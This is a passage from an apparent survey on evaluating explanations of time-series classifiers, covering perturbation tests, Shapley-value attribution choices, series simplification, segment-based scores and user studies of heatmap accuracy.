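where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 1$ and equally large classes, this is simply the lower of the two class averages. For one network on FordA, with occlusion as the attribution method and zeros as the replacement, the score fell from 0.205 to −0.001. One class must therefore have averaged about 0.41 and the other about 0. If one class made up 90% of the test set, the same explanations would average either 0.37 or 0.04, depending on which class it was.

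Baer and colleagues suspect the networks had learned to associate certain replacement values with one class. Setting the important readings to zero could then strengthen a prediction, even if the explanation had identified them correctly. The replacements with the best average scores often had the widest gaps between classes, so choosing a replacement for its high average may also introduce this bias.

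An earlier remedy, which Madsen and colleagues also describe, is to train the network on series with gaps. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, overwrote random blocks of each training series with noise, up to 80% of the series in total, and then used the same noise in the perturbation test.

Turbé and colleagues compared six attribution methods on three networks and three datasets. On their main measure, Shapley value sampling came first or joint first in eight of the nine combinations. KernelSHAP came last in all nine and did about as well as random scores. Both methods estimate Shapley values, so the gap probably reflects how hard those values are to estimate when a series has hundreds of readings.

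The remedy works only for networks trained in this way, so a hospital with a finished network would have to retrain it. It also solves only the problem that the gaps are unfamiliar to the network. A network trained on plenty of noise may still associate noise with one class.

### Edges and plateaus

When a signal steps up and stays there, people tend to see a plateau, but a network may respond only to its edges. Suppose a plateau lasts 60 readings and a faithful explanation marks only the first and last. If an engineer marked the whole plateau, the explanation's plausibility, measured by intersection over union with the engineer's marks, would be 2/60, or about 0.03. An explanation that marked all 60 readings would have a plausibility of 1 but would misrepresent what the network responds to.

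Baer and colleagues ran into this problem in a follow-up study, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), which added plateaus and other patterns to artificial series. Explanations of the classifiers trained on plateaus scored low on both overlap with the plateau and perturbation tests. The researchers think the attribution methods probably concentrated on the points where the values changed. The scores alone don't show whether the networks used only those points or also used others that the methods missed.

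A heatmap can also mark the edges correctly without showing the viewer why the network chose a class. In one dataset, the plateaus had the same height in both classes but lasted 30 readings in one class and 60 in the other. The edges of a short plateau look just like those of a long one, so a network that uses the edges must also use the distance between them, which a heatmap cannot mark.

### Curves that most people cannot read

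Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models*, call time-series data unintuitive. If a heatmap highlights the snow behind a husky, a viewer can tell that something is wrong. If it highlights a quarter of a second of a heart recording, most viewers can't tell whether that is a sensible place to look, so they can't reject an odd explanation or learn much from an accurate one.

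Turbé and colleagues illustrate the difficulty by applying four attribution methods to one network's classification of a heart recording. The heatmaps differ greatly, and a cardiologist has a basis for choosing between them, but a lay person doesn't. The network had to detect right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, and Shapley value sampling marked a short stretch that cardiologists also examine when they diagnose it. The heatmap also showed that the network relied almost entirely on one of the recording's leads, although doctors commonly use criteria that involve others. A specialist might see this as a weakness, but a patient would have no reason to. Who rates plausibility therefore matters even more for time series than for photographs.

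Marking the right place may not be enough either. Rezaei and Liu built artificial series in which a small zigzag determined the class but trends and seasonal cycles obscured it. The network classified every series correctly, and DeepLIFT marked the correct location. The zigzag was still hard to make out in the curve, and its shape became clear only when Rezaei and Liu split the series into components and explained each one separately. The heatmaps of foxes in Colin and colleagues' experiment also showed only where to look, but in these series the viewer may not see the pattern even after looking there.

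Colours can also mislead viewers about how much each reading matters. Turbé and colleagues found that the scores were more useful for ranking readings than for measuring their contributions. A reading with a score of 0.1 does not necessarily account for 10% of a prediction, but a viewer may well assume that a patch twice as bright is twice as important.

### Readings that predict one another

Neighbouring readings usually depend on each other, which makes it unclear what it means for a model to use one of them. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) shows this with models that forecast the next value of a series from two readings, $x_1$ and $x_2$. In the data, the second reading is always a fixed multiple of the first, $x_2 = d\,x_1$. Two of the models are

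$$f_1 = b\,x_2, \qquad f_3 = b\,x_2 + g\,(x_2 - d\,x_1)$$

The bracket in $f_3$ is zero for every series that can occur, so the models always make the same forecast. Yet KernelSHAP gives $x_1$ an average score of 0 under $f_1$ and 0.20 under $f_3$.

Suppose $b = 1$, $d = 0.5$ and $g = 0.5$, and both readings average 0. For the series 2, 1, both models forecast 1. To measure what $x_1$ contributes, KernelSHAP replaces it with its average, 0, and leaves $x_2$ at 1. Then $f_1$ still forecasts 1, but $f_3$ forecasts 1.5. The score under $f_3$ thus comes from a pair of readings, 0 and 1, that never occurs in the data.

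In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues call this approach interventional because it breaks the dependence between the features. Under it, each feature's score in a linear model is its coefficient times its distance from its average. The coefficient of $x_1$ in $f_3$ is $-gd$, or −0.25, so $x_1$ scores −0.5. The observational approach infers missing readings from known ones. Either reading is then enough to work out the other and the forecast, so the two share the credit equally.

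| Scores for the series 2, 1 | $x_1$ under $f_1$ | $x_2$ under $f_1$ | $x_1$ under $f_3$ | $x_2$ under $f_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Observational | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The 2026 paper treats the interventional score for $x_1$ under $f_3$ as an error. It requires a faithful explanation to depend only on how a model behaves on realistic inputs, so $f_1$ and $f_3$ must receive the same explanation. It also requires a score of zero for any reading that adds nothing once the others are known. The observational scores meet the first requirement but not the second, because they give $x_1$ a nonzero score under a model that never uses it.

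The second requirement is too strict in this example. Because $x_1$ and $x_2$ determine each other, neither adds information once the other is known, so both readings should score zero, even though the forecast varies with them. The paper still treats $x_2$ as the cause of the forecast, but its own condition gives no reason to prefer $x_2$ to $x_1$.

On the rival view, $f_3$ does use $x_1$, since changing $x_1$ alone changes its output. Chen and colleagues discuss an axiom called Dummy, which gives a feature a score of zero if changing it never affects the output. This applies to $x_1$ in $f_1$ but not in $f_3$. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) likewise argue that the right way to drop features is to replace them independently. The difference between the models matters when the usual relation breaks. A maintenance engineer would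 want to know why $f_3$'s forecast is off by half when a sensor fails and reports 0 for $x_1$ while $x_2$ is 1.

Someone who sees only normal series could not discover this difference. In a forward simulation test with realistic inputs, people who thought the model was $f_1$ would predict $f_3$ perfectly. The test would measure real understanding of the model's ordinary behaviour but would not reveal a fact about its computation.

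Faithfulness to the formula can also hide something people need to know. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it to suppress its dependence on the entry for sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of people and had similar observational scores, but the interventional score for sex fell to zero in the adjusted version. A model can use other entries as a proxy for sex, and an auditor looking for discrimination should care about that even if the formula no longer includes sex.

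Observational scores carry the opposite risk, since they can assign importance to a feature that the model ignores. In one test by Chen and colleagues, a linear model predicted death within five years without using body mass index, yet these scores assigned the index some importance.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the purpose. In a test with loan data, they reset applicants' features to the average, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The model's estimated default risk fell much faster when they used the interventional scores to set the order. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional score equals the change that such a reset produces. The test shows what the interventional scores measure, but not that real applicants could change one feature without affecting others.

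In their other test, they simulated patients' responses to a drug so that 40 of 1,000 genes determined the result, then fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Observational scores recovered more of the 40 than interventional scores did, because they spread credit to related genes that the model had left out. A biologist looking for genes to study would therefore prefer the observational scores. But a different linear model, which itself spreads weight across related genes, did about as well with interventional scores. It took seconds to fit, while calculating the observational scores took six hours.

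Six years later, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a further option: separating a feature's direct effect on the output from its indirect effect through other features. For $f_1$, an explanation could then credit an early reading for influencing a later one without implying that the formula uses the early reading. But the researcher has to know which reading influences which. Time order helps, although an outside cause may affect both readings.

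Methods designed for time series don't solve the problem either. The 2026 paper tested two, FIT and WinIT, which replace a removed reading with a realistic value. Both gave $x_1$ a score of zero under $f_1$ and $f_3$, as the paper requires. But they also gave it zero under another model, $f_2 = b\,x_2 + g\,x_1$, on data where $x_2$ no longer follows exactly from $x_1$. There $x_1$ affects the forecast directly, so both methods missed a real dependence. KernelSHAP gave $x_1$ a score of 0.42 in the same case.

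These examples come from forecasting, where the output is a number, but classifiers face the same problem. In the factory where every machine starts at 1 and changes its level at most once, "flag any rise of more than 3" and "flag any reading above 4" agree on every series. Explanation A describes the first rule and B the second. If models that agree on realistic inputs had to receive identical explanations, the explanations could not distinguish these two rules.

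### When the tests favour different classes

In their follow-up study, Baer and colleagues compared perturbation tests with ground-truth tests on series in which they had planted the class-defining pattern. Each series consisted of 150 readings of random noise, with a plateau, a bump, a sine wave or a rising trend added at a random position. For each shape, the classes differed in the pattern's height (1 or 2) in one dataset and in its length (30 or 60 readings) in another. Class 1 always had the higher or longer pattern. Each of the eight datasets had 1,000 training series and 300 test series.

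They trained two networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on every dataset. Accuracy was at least 90%, except for InceptionTime on bumps of different heights, where it was 72%. They explained the decisions with gradients, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. The ground-truth score measured how well the readings that an explanation ranked highest matched the planted pattern, with 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. For the degradation score, they used either zeros or noise to replace as many readings as the pattern contained.

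Ground-truth scores were better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, and in two of those the class 1 average was more than double the class 0 average. Perturbation scores were better for class 0 in six. The two tests therefore favoured opposite classes in at least five datasets. Baer and colleagues also checked whether the same explanations did well on both tests. Within each dataset and class, the rank correlations ran from −0.18 to 0.29, so an explanation's result on one test was a poor predictor of its result on the other.

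The two networks differ in a way that the overall averages don't show. On sine waves of different heights, with Integrated Gradients as the explanation method and zeros as the replacement values, ResNet's degradation score was 0.78 for the low waves and −0.07 for the high ones. InceptionTime's scores were 0.54 and 0.42. Both networks classified nearly every series correctly, so poor accuracy does not explain ResNet's larger difference. Flattening part of a low wave should, if anything, make it look even lower, so ResNet's loss of confidence in the low class probably reflects how it reacts to flat segments.

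When the two criteria disagree, the fault may lie with the ground-truth score rather than the perturbation test. Ground-truth scores are valid only if a good explanation covers the whole planted pattern and nothing else. Turbé and colleagues had already objected to this assumption, because a network may need only part of the pattern and may use information outside it. They judged explanations by perturbation even on their own artificial data. Baer and colleagues accept that this might happen and give points of change as an example. If an experimenter plants 60 readings and expects an explanation to highlight all of them, the score may measure agreement with that expectation rather than with what the network uses.

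There is a reason to suspect that their networks could find information outside the patterns. Baer and colleagues standardised the series before training, and they note that a zero then stands for the average. If they standardised each series separately, the plateau also shifted the readings around it. A plateau of height 2 that covers a share $p$ of a series raises its mean to $2p$ and its variance to about $1 + 4p(1-p)$. After standardisation, the readings outside the plateau average

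$$\frac{-2p}{\sqrt{1 + 4p(1-p)}}$$

This is −0.31 for the short plateaus and −0.57 for the long ones. With 90 or more such readings to average, a network could often identify the class from the background alone. In both networks, Integrated Gradients and occlusion overlapped the planted pattern less than random scores would on the long plateaus. This could mean that the networks used the background or that the methods failed.

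Researchers could settle this by checking whether the network relies on the planted pattern, as Bastings and colleagues did with cue words in text. They could change the background while keeping the pattern, then do the reverse, and compare the outputs. Without such a check, a low ground-truth score could mean that the explanation is unfaithful, that the network learned something unexpected, or that it needed only a few of the planted readings.

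### Classifiers that add up their segments

Some newer classifiers avoid post-hoc attribution by making each segment's contribution part of the decision. In *AnchorMoE* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a network divides a series into short patches and computes a contribution from each patch to every class. The score for class $c$ is the sum

$$u_c = \sum_{p=1}^{P} A_{p,c}$$

where $A_{p,c}$ is the contribution of patch $p$. A user can read these numbers directly from the calculation, so the explanation is exact at this level. Xie and colleagues warn that such a model might accurately report that it relied on background noise. To prevent this, they train its components to specialise in different patterns and reduce the contributions of unreliable patches.

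The sum still leaves much unexplained. A network computes each patch's contribution partly from a comparison between that patch and the average of all patches, so changing one patch can alter the contributions of others. A contribution of 2 shows how much a patch added, but not whether its height, slope or frequency mattered. If engines differ in the length of a cycle, every patch might contribute about the same amount, and the heatmap would again be flat.

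*TimeSliver* (Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) also combines segments linearly, and scores how much each moment counts for or against the predicted class. Its accuracy came within 2% of the best alternatives across 26 public datasets, and its attributions beat those of other methods by 11% across seven datasets. The loss of accuracy thus seems small. But the evaluation uses artificial data with known answers as well as real recordings, and the evidence from the artificial data depends on the assumption that the classifier uses what the experimenters planted.

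## Experiments on simplified and inaccurate explanations of time series

A long time series contains more detail than most viewers can take in, so several research groups have tried replacing the curve with a simpler one or scoring a few long segments instead of hundreds of readings. They have mostly used computed metrics to check how much the simpler version loses. Few researchers have tested explanations of time series on people, but a 2026 experiment did, varying only the accuracy of the explanations.

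### Joining a few readings with straight lines

Marti-Perez, Håvardstun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification*, simplify a series by keeping some of its readings and joining them with straight lines. The lines supply values for the dropped readings, so the simplified series is as long as the original and the classifier can process it unchanged. Two measures describe the result. For a simplification method $A$, a classifier $f$ and a sample $P$ of series with $n$ readings each,

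$$\text{complexity} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P}\frac{k(x)}{n}, \qquad \text{loyalty} = \frac{|\{x \in P : f(x) = f(A(x))\}|}{|P|}$$

where $k(x)$ is the number of readings kept. Complexity is the average share of readings kept, and loyalty is the share of simplified series that the classifier puts in the same class as the originals. Complexity is a readability score, while loyalty measures agreement with the model's outputs, so the two measures put a number on the trade-off between the criteria.

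One common way to choose the readings is the Ramer–Douglas–Peucker algorithm (RDP), which needs a tolerance $\alpha$:

1. Draw a straight line from the first reading to the last.
2. Find the reading farthest from the line.
3. If its distance is at most $\alpha$, drop everything between the two ends.
4. Otherwise keep that reading, split the series there, and repeat the procedure on each part.

The fault detector's series is 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, with neighbouring readings one unit apart in time. The third and fourth readings are both about 1.25 from the line joining the first and last. With a tolerance of 1, RDP keeps one of them, say the third, and splits the series there. The part before it is flat, so RDP keeps no more readings from it. In the part after it, the fourth reading is 1.6 from the new line, so RDP keeps that too. Joined by straight lines, the four kept readings reproduce the series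 exactly. With a tolerance of 1.5, RDP keeps only the two ends and produces a steady ramp in which no rise exceeds 0.8, so the detector no longer flags the series.

Marti-Perez and colleagues compared four such algorithms on 28 public datasets whose series all had fewer than 200 readings. They trained a convolutional network on each dataset, simplified 100 randomly chosen series at 100 levels of detail, and recorded how often the network's label stayed the same. The table shows the average share of readings that each algorithm had to keep.

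| Loyalty | Optimal Simplification | RDP | Visvalingam–Whyatt | Bottom-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 12% | 14% | 19% |
| 85% | 14% | 15% | 15% | 24% |
| 90% | 17% | 19% | 19% | 30% |
| 95% | 22% | 26% | 25% | 39% |

Optimal Simplification finds the curve that minimises squared error plus a penalty for each segment. It did best overall, but its running time grows with the cube of the series length, so RDP is more practical for long recordings. Visvalingam–Whyatt repeatedly drops the reading that forms the smallest triangle with its neighbours. The bottom-up method merges neighbouring pieces while the error stays small. Its result was weak, partly because it was designed to minimise something other than the segment count used in the comparison.

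The averages combine very different results from individual datasets. RDP reached 95% loyalty with two straight lines on a set of gesture recordings with 150 readings each, but needed 93 lines on a dataset with 14 classes and 131 readings per series. Simplification worked best on regular series with repeating patterns and a changing average level.

A loyalty of 80% can also be worse than chance. If a classifier puts 90% of the original series and 90% of the simplified ones in the same class, the two sets of labels would agree 82% of the time even if they were unrelated. Marti-Perez and colleagues correct for this with Cohen's kappa when they rank the algorithms, but the percentages in the table are uncorrected.

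They conclude that simplified series make classifiers much more interpretable than the originals do. No people took part, so the evidence for readability is the small number of segments and a test on the language model GPT-4.1. They showed it four simplified series from each of two classes, labelled by the network, and asked it to classify 50 more. An answer counted as correct if it matched the network's label for the original series.

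GPT-4.1 did best with an intermediate amount of detail. Very crude curves had lost information it needed, while the full series seemed to contain too much. Its best accuracy averaged 82%, with 39% of the readings kept. On a heartbeat dataset with 96 readings per series, its accuracy peaked at 86% with 53 segments, which is still a complex curve. The network's own labels had mostly stabilised at a much lower level of detail. The 82% somewhat overstates GPT-4.1's performance because it averages the highest score for each dataset, chosen after the results were known.

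### The same label for a different reason

Loyalty measures only whether a simplified series keeps its label, so a simplification can be loyal even if a different feature of the series now produces that label. For example, the fault detector flags the series 1, 5.2, 1, 1, 5, 5 because of its largest rise, which is 4.2, between the first two readings. Replacing the second reading with a straight line between its neighbours gives 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5. The detector still flags the series, but the largest rise is now between the fourth and fifth readings. A viewer would wrongly conclude that the late jump caused the original flag, when the early spike did.

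Loyalty can also fail for reasons unrelated to the detail that simplification removes. Jagged training recordings may contain no long straight lines, so a network trained on them might change its decision because the simplified series is unnaturally smooth. The objection that perturbation tests use inputs outside the training distribution therefore applies to loyalty too.

Telle, Ferri and Håvardstun (2024), in *Optimal Robust Simplifications for Explaining Time Series Classifications*, ask for more than a matching label. Among the simplifications that keep the label, their method looks for the one that minimises

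$$a \cdot \text{error} + b \cdot \text{segments} + c \cdot \text{fragility}$$

Error is the squared distance from the original curve. Fragility is the share of slightly altered versions of the simplified curve that the classifier puts in another class. The method creates these versions by moving the points where lines meet, raising or lowering them by up to 10% of the data's range. The user sets the weights $a$, $b$ and $c$.

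The search has two stages because a classifier's response to part of a series poorly predicts its response to the whole. The method first lists the simplifications with the lowest scores based only on error and number of segments, then calculates the fragility of each one that keeps the label. Fragility is at most 1, so it can add at most $c$ to a score. If the lowest and highest initial scores on the list differ by at least $c$, no simplification missing from the list could have a better final score than the best one on it.

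This requirement rules out curves that barely keep their label, but a curve that keeps its label for the wrong reason can still pass. The misleading series 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 passes easily. The original readings range from 1 to 5.2, so the alterations are at most 0.42 each way and the late rise stays above 3.1. To detect the problem, a researcher would have to compare what the classifier uses in the two curves. For instance, removing the late jump from both would make the flag disappear only from the simplified one.

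Røkholt (2026), in *Machine Teaching for Explainable AI in Industry*, later applied robust simplifications to electric car charging sessions that a model had labelled normal or abnormal, and selected small sets of examples to teach the model's behaviour. The learners were again language models, and their performance after teaching depended on whether they saw simplified curves, raw curves or both overlaid, and in what order. Røkholt warns that language models with fixed weights are a limited substitute for human learners.

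### Scoring segments instead of readings

A segment-based attribution keeps the original curve but gives each segment a single score, so a viewer considers a handful of scores instead of hundreds. The researcher must decide where to divide the curve.

Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *InteDisUX*, let the classifier influence that decision. Their method cuts a series into short equal segments and adds up the Integrated Gradients scores inside each one. It then repeatedly merges two neighbouring segments, each time choosing the merger that makes neighbouring segments most distinct from one another. A merger qualifies only if it leaves them at least as distinct as before and does not lower a faithfulness score, and the method stops when no merger qualifies. To calculate the faithfulness score, it reverses the order of the readings in the most important segment and measures how far the network's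 confidence in the true class falls.

On 12 public datasets, Tran and colleagues obtained higher faithfulness scores than three methods based on LIME. On one heartbeat dataset, for example, their method scored 0.67 and the best LIME-based method 0.22. But their method also uses the faithfulness score to choose its segments, which gives it an obvious advantage in this comparison. A version that ignored the score when merging segments still beat the most recent LIME-based method on 8 of the 12 datasets. When Tran and colleagues kept that method's segments and changed only how the segments were scored, Integrated Gradients did better on 11. So part of the improvement doesn't come from optimising for the faithfulness score.

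The test can fail to distinguish between explanations. Reversing the last three readings of 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 changes nothing, and reversing the third and fourth gives 1, 1, 5, 1, 5, 5, which the fault detector still flags, so explanations A and B would both score 0. The score also tracks the true class instead of the predicted one, which makes it a strange way to judge explanations of wrong predictions. Tran and colleagues did not test the method with users, although its full name includes "user-centric".

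*SOFI*, presented in *Sparseness-optimized feature importance for time series classification* (2026), also searches directly for a good test result. It ranks segments so that altering them in order degrades the classifier's performance as fast as possible. Ideally, experts define the segments. In simulations, its explanations were up to 16 times more faithful than those of rival methods and 1.4 times sparser. The paper proves that the best ranking is unique if the segments' effects add up. Otherwise, several rankings can be equally good, so a viewer shown one of them should not read much into the exact order.

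Elaborate methods of choosing segments may be unnecessary. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) compared eight segmentation methods on five datasets and four classifiers, using SHAP to score the segments. They conclude that the number of segments affects the quality of an explanation more than the segmentation method does, and that equal-length segments usually work at least as well as those chosen by more sophisticated methods. The experiments support the second conclusion more directly, because they compare the methods with one another, while the paper reports little about the effect of changing the number of segments.

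Dividing each segment's score equally among its readings helped when the segments had very uneven lengths. Suppose SHAP gives a segment of 50 readings a score of 0.5 and a segment of 5 readings a score of 0.4. If every reading gets its segment's full score, the readings in the long segment rank first. If the scores are divided, each reading gets 0.01 in the long segment and 0.08 in the short one, so those in the short segment rank first. Dividing the scores also keeps SHAP's property that they add up to the correct total.

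The computed measures sometimes disagreed about which replacement value to use. For one hand-gesture classifier, SHAP's explanations scored better with zeros on one measure and with the average series on another. These measures also cannot show whether viewers find equal-length segments useful. A boundary between two such segments may fall in the middle of a heartbeat, and a cardiologist might prefer a segment that contains the whole beat even if it scores slightly worse.

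### Examples for novices, dashboards for operators

In *XAI for Time Series Classification*, Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues (2024) tested whether people learn more about a classifier when they have more ways to explore it. Their 65 volunteers were students and researchers in informatics. Each time series covered 24 hours and came from one of three sources: electricity demand in Italy (winter or summer), pedestrians on a Melbourne street corner (weekend or weekday) and an electric car charging station (weekend or weekday).

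One group of volunteers saw three prototypes from each class. A second group saw the same prototypes, each with a counterfactual from the other class. A third group could also change any reading and watch the classifier's label, its confidence and the counterfactual update immediately. All the volunteers then predicted the classifier's label for ten new series per dataset.

| Material | Electricity | Pedestrians | Car charging | All |
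|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 65.9% | 79.4% | 65.3% | 70.2% |
| Prototypes and counterfactuals | 61.9% | 81.3% | 54.4% | 65.9% |
| Prototypes, counterfactuals and model inspection | 60.2% | 76.2% | 55.7% | 64.0% |

The group with the least material did best overall. Håvardstun and colleagues suggest that non-experts may be unable to use the additional information. They also suggest that people who saw only prototypes may have formed a rough rule that worked most of the time, while people who could experiment found exceptions to it and abandoned it without finding a better one. If so, experimenting taught people something true about the classifier but made them worse at predicting its output. Alternatively, the third group may not have tried very hard. Its members had far more to explore but spent about 16 minutes on average, like everyone else.

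The differences may also be due to chance. Accuracy varied by 14 to 20 points within each group, much more than it differed between groups, and the paper reports no significance test. Every group saw explanations, so the results don't show how much the prototypes helped. The classifiers of electricity demand and pedestrians were right 98% and 96% of the time, so anyone who could guess the season or the day from the curve could usually predict the classifier's answer too. This didn't work for car charging, because the classifier was right only 57% of the time, less often than if it had always answered "weekday". People found that classifier the hardest to predict.

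Experts may ignore explanations altogether because they can rely on their own knowledge. In *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 control-room operators from mining and paper pulp production. The operators used a dashboard for a model that forecasts a key process value, so the model was not a classifier. The dashboard showed which sensors the model weighted most heavily and those sensors' recent readings. The researchers covered the forecast with a piece of paper and asked the operators to point to where the line would go.

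Brorsson and colleagues describe how 13 operators tried to predict the model's output. Only 4 of them used the explanations. The others looked at their usual sensors and predicted where the process was heading, as they do every day at work. Because a good forecaster will often match a good model without using the explanations, Brorsson and colleagues recommend including cases where the model is wrong, as Hase and Bansal did.

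The interviews also showed that operators in the mining plant had trouble finding what they needed. After several questions, they explained that the dashboard left out sensors they usually rely on. No faithfulness score would have detected this problem, because a list of the model's most important sensors could be perfectly faithful and still not let operators compare the model's evidence with their own.

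### Heatmaps that mark the wrong place

The studies of volunteers and operators varied the form of the explanations or did not vary them at all, while Baer and colleagues varied only their accuracy. They recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and randomly divided them into four groups. Each group saw heatmaps of a different accuracy and tried to predict the decisions of what they believed was an AI.

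There was no actual model. A program generated series of 200 readings by adding a pattern to a random walk, a curve that moves up and down unpredictably. The pattern lasted 30 readings and was a peak in class A and a valley in class B. The random walk had peaks and valleys of similar size, so viewers could not identify the pattern without a heatmap. The program placed the pattern at random, so the position of the highlighted region did not reveal the class, and viewers had to look at the curve inside it.

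With fully correct heatmaps, the highlighted region matched the pattern. For the other groups, Baer and colleagues shifted the region left or right so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the pattern. All the heatmaps had the same amount of blur and noise, so only the position differed. Each participant predicted the class of 20 series and learned the correct answer after each one. They then predicted 20 more, with heatmaps but without feedback. Their score was based on these 20, and guessing would give 50%.

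| Overlap with the pattern | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | People who named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

The groups with 70% and 55% overlap did clearly worse than the group with fully correct heatmaps. The result for the group with 85% overlap is inconclusive. Its accuracy was 6.6 percentage points lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Before the experiment, Baer and colleagues had set 10 points, or two more errors in 20 predictions, as the smallest loss they wanted to be able to rule out. The interval includes both that loss and no loss, so the experiment does not show that a heatmap with 85% overlap is good enough.

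From 85% to 70%, accuracy fell by another 8.1 points, a statistically significant drop. From 70% to 55%, it fell by only 1.9 points, and the data rule out a loss of 10 points. Baer and colleagues see signs of a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make little difference.

The plateau is weaker evidence for a threshold than it seems, because people with 70% overlap were already only 4.4 points above guessing and their accuracy could not fall much further. The estimated losses for the first two steps were similar, at 6.6 and 8.1 points, so a steady decline that stops when people start guessing would fit the four averages about as well as a threshold would. An easier task, in which people with 70% overlap still did fairly well, could distinguish the two.

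### Who learned the rule

People shown fully correct heatmaps averaged .690, but few scored near that average. Their scores formed two clusters, one high and one near 50%. Of the 51 people, 23 correctly predicted at least 80% of the decisions. Among people shown heatmaps with 70% or 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. Less accurate heatmaps thus reduced the number of people who learned to predict the decisions, rather than lowering everyone's score slightly.

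People who learned did so quickly. The group shown fully correct heatmaps was reliably more accurate than chance by the seventh series of training. The other groups never reached that level during training, although people shown heatmaps with 85% overlap did better in the test that followed.

It is unclear why so many people failed with perfect heatmaps. Across all four groups, 23 people described the AI's rule only in terms of the highlighting, for instance by saying that it focused on the hot areas. They may not have understood that the heatmap showed where to look for the answer in the curve underneath. Researchers can partly guard against this, as in the user study for *INSIGHTS* (2026), a method that explains time-series predictors through selected examples. Participants first learned how to read the graphs and answered a question to show that they understood them. Baer and colleagues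 also checked comprehension beforehand, but that did not ensure that people could use the heatmaps.

Eleven people who saw fully correct heatmaps scored high but could not name the peaks and valleys. Nine of them named something else, such as a trend, and two reported no pattern. Someone guessing would score that high, with 16 or more out of 20 right, only about once in 170 attempts, so these people must have picked up something that follows the rule closely. A single written question can't show whether they lacked the words for the rule or had a false idea that usually worked, so Baer and colleagues suggest asking people to think aloud while they predict.

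Conversely, with 85% overlap, 17 people named the correct rule, more than with perfect heatmaps, but 9 of them scored below 80%. Baer and colleagues point out that a brief mention of "peaks" counted as correct even if the person understood little. The heatmaps were also inaccurate in the test, so a person who knew the rule could still apply it to the wrong part of the curve. Lower scores may therefore reflect worse guidance during the test as well as worse understanding. Giving everyone fully correct heatmaps in the test would have shown more clearly what each group had learned.

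People's sense of understanding fell much less than their accuracy. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. This dropped to 40% with 70% overlap and 37% with 55% overlap, although almost nobody in those two groups could name the rule and their predictions were close to guessing.

Self-ratings correlated with accuracy mainly when the heatmaps were fully correct, and even then only weakly to moderately (.28 to .43, depending on the question). In the other groups, most of the correlations were near zero. Within the group that saw correct heatmaps, only people who predicted well showed the correlation, but this result is shaky because it comes from splitting a small group by accuracy, one of the two variables being correlated. Still, satisfaction ratings would give a developer little help in detecting that an explanation had failed.

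### How each side can use the result

Researchers who put faithfulness first now have experimental evidence that it matters to people. People predicted the AI's decisions less accurately when the heatmaps were moved off the pattern but otherwise unchanged. The experiments with images had compared whole methods and found no such link. The ratings also support Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against asking people how good an explanation is, since more than a third of the people shown the least accurate heatmaps thought they understood the AI.

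Those who judge explanations by understanding can point to the 28 people who scored below 80% despite having perfect heatmaps. Nobody could have predicted this from a faithfulness score, because their heatmaps were as faithful as the format allowed. An improvement from 85% to 100% on such a score also wouldn't prove that people benefit. Baer and colleagues want researchers to check computed scores against human results before assuming that a higher score means better understanding, though they don't reject the scores themselves.

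Neither side can extend the result to simplification in general. A shifted heatmap misses part of the pattern and also marks something irrelevant. A heatmap that covered only the middle 55% of a peak would miss about as much but add nothing false, and people might still easily tell the peak from a valley. The experiment tested neither this kind of omission, which philosophers who defend simplified explanations have in mind, nor straight-line simplifications of the curve.

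The percentages are also hard to apply to real attribution methods. They measure overlap with a known pattern, but most evaluations of real networks use perturbation tests. Baer and colleagues found little agreement between the two measures in their earlier study of planted patterns, so a deletion score can't show whether a method's heatmaps are closer to the 85% group or the 55% group. Real methods may also make other errors, such as scattering importance over many places.

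Every group received some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether an inaccurate heatmap is worse than none. People shown heatmaps with 55% overlap may have done badly because the heatmap drew their attention away from the pattern, or because the task is almost impossible without good guidance. Adding a group that saw only the curves would have distinguished between these possibilities.

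The participants were lay people who spent a median of about 12 minutes on an artificial task. A cardiologist reading a heart recording might notice that a heatmap has shifted off the relevant wave and correct for it, or might trust it because it highlights another wave that doctors also examine. Neither the volunteers' curves nor the operators' dashboards can show which would happen. In March 2026, Schlegel and Seidl still listed user studies in each field of application as future work for counterfactual explanations of time series.

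The experiment also leaves open the central question of whether people benefit from accurate information about the model or about the task. The simulated AI was always right and followed the same rule that defined the classes, so a heatmap that was correct about the AI was also correct about the task. Baer and colleagues propose a further study that would vary the two separately. In such a study, an AI might rely on a spurious pattern, and some participants would see heatmaps marking that pattern while others saw heatmaps marking the real difference between the classes. If people benefit from faithfulness to the model, those who see the spurious pattern marked should be better at predicting the AI, and perhaps at noticing that it is wrong.

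## Explanations of text classifiers and language models

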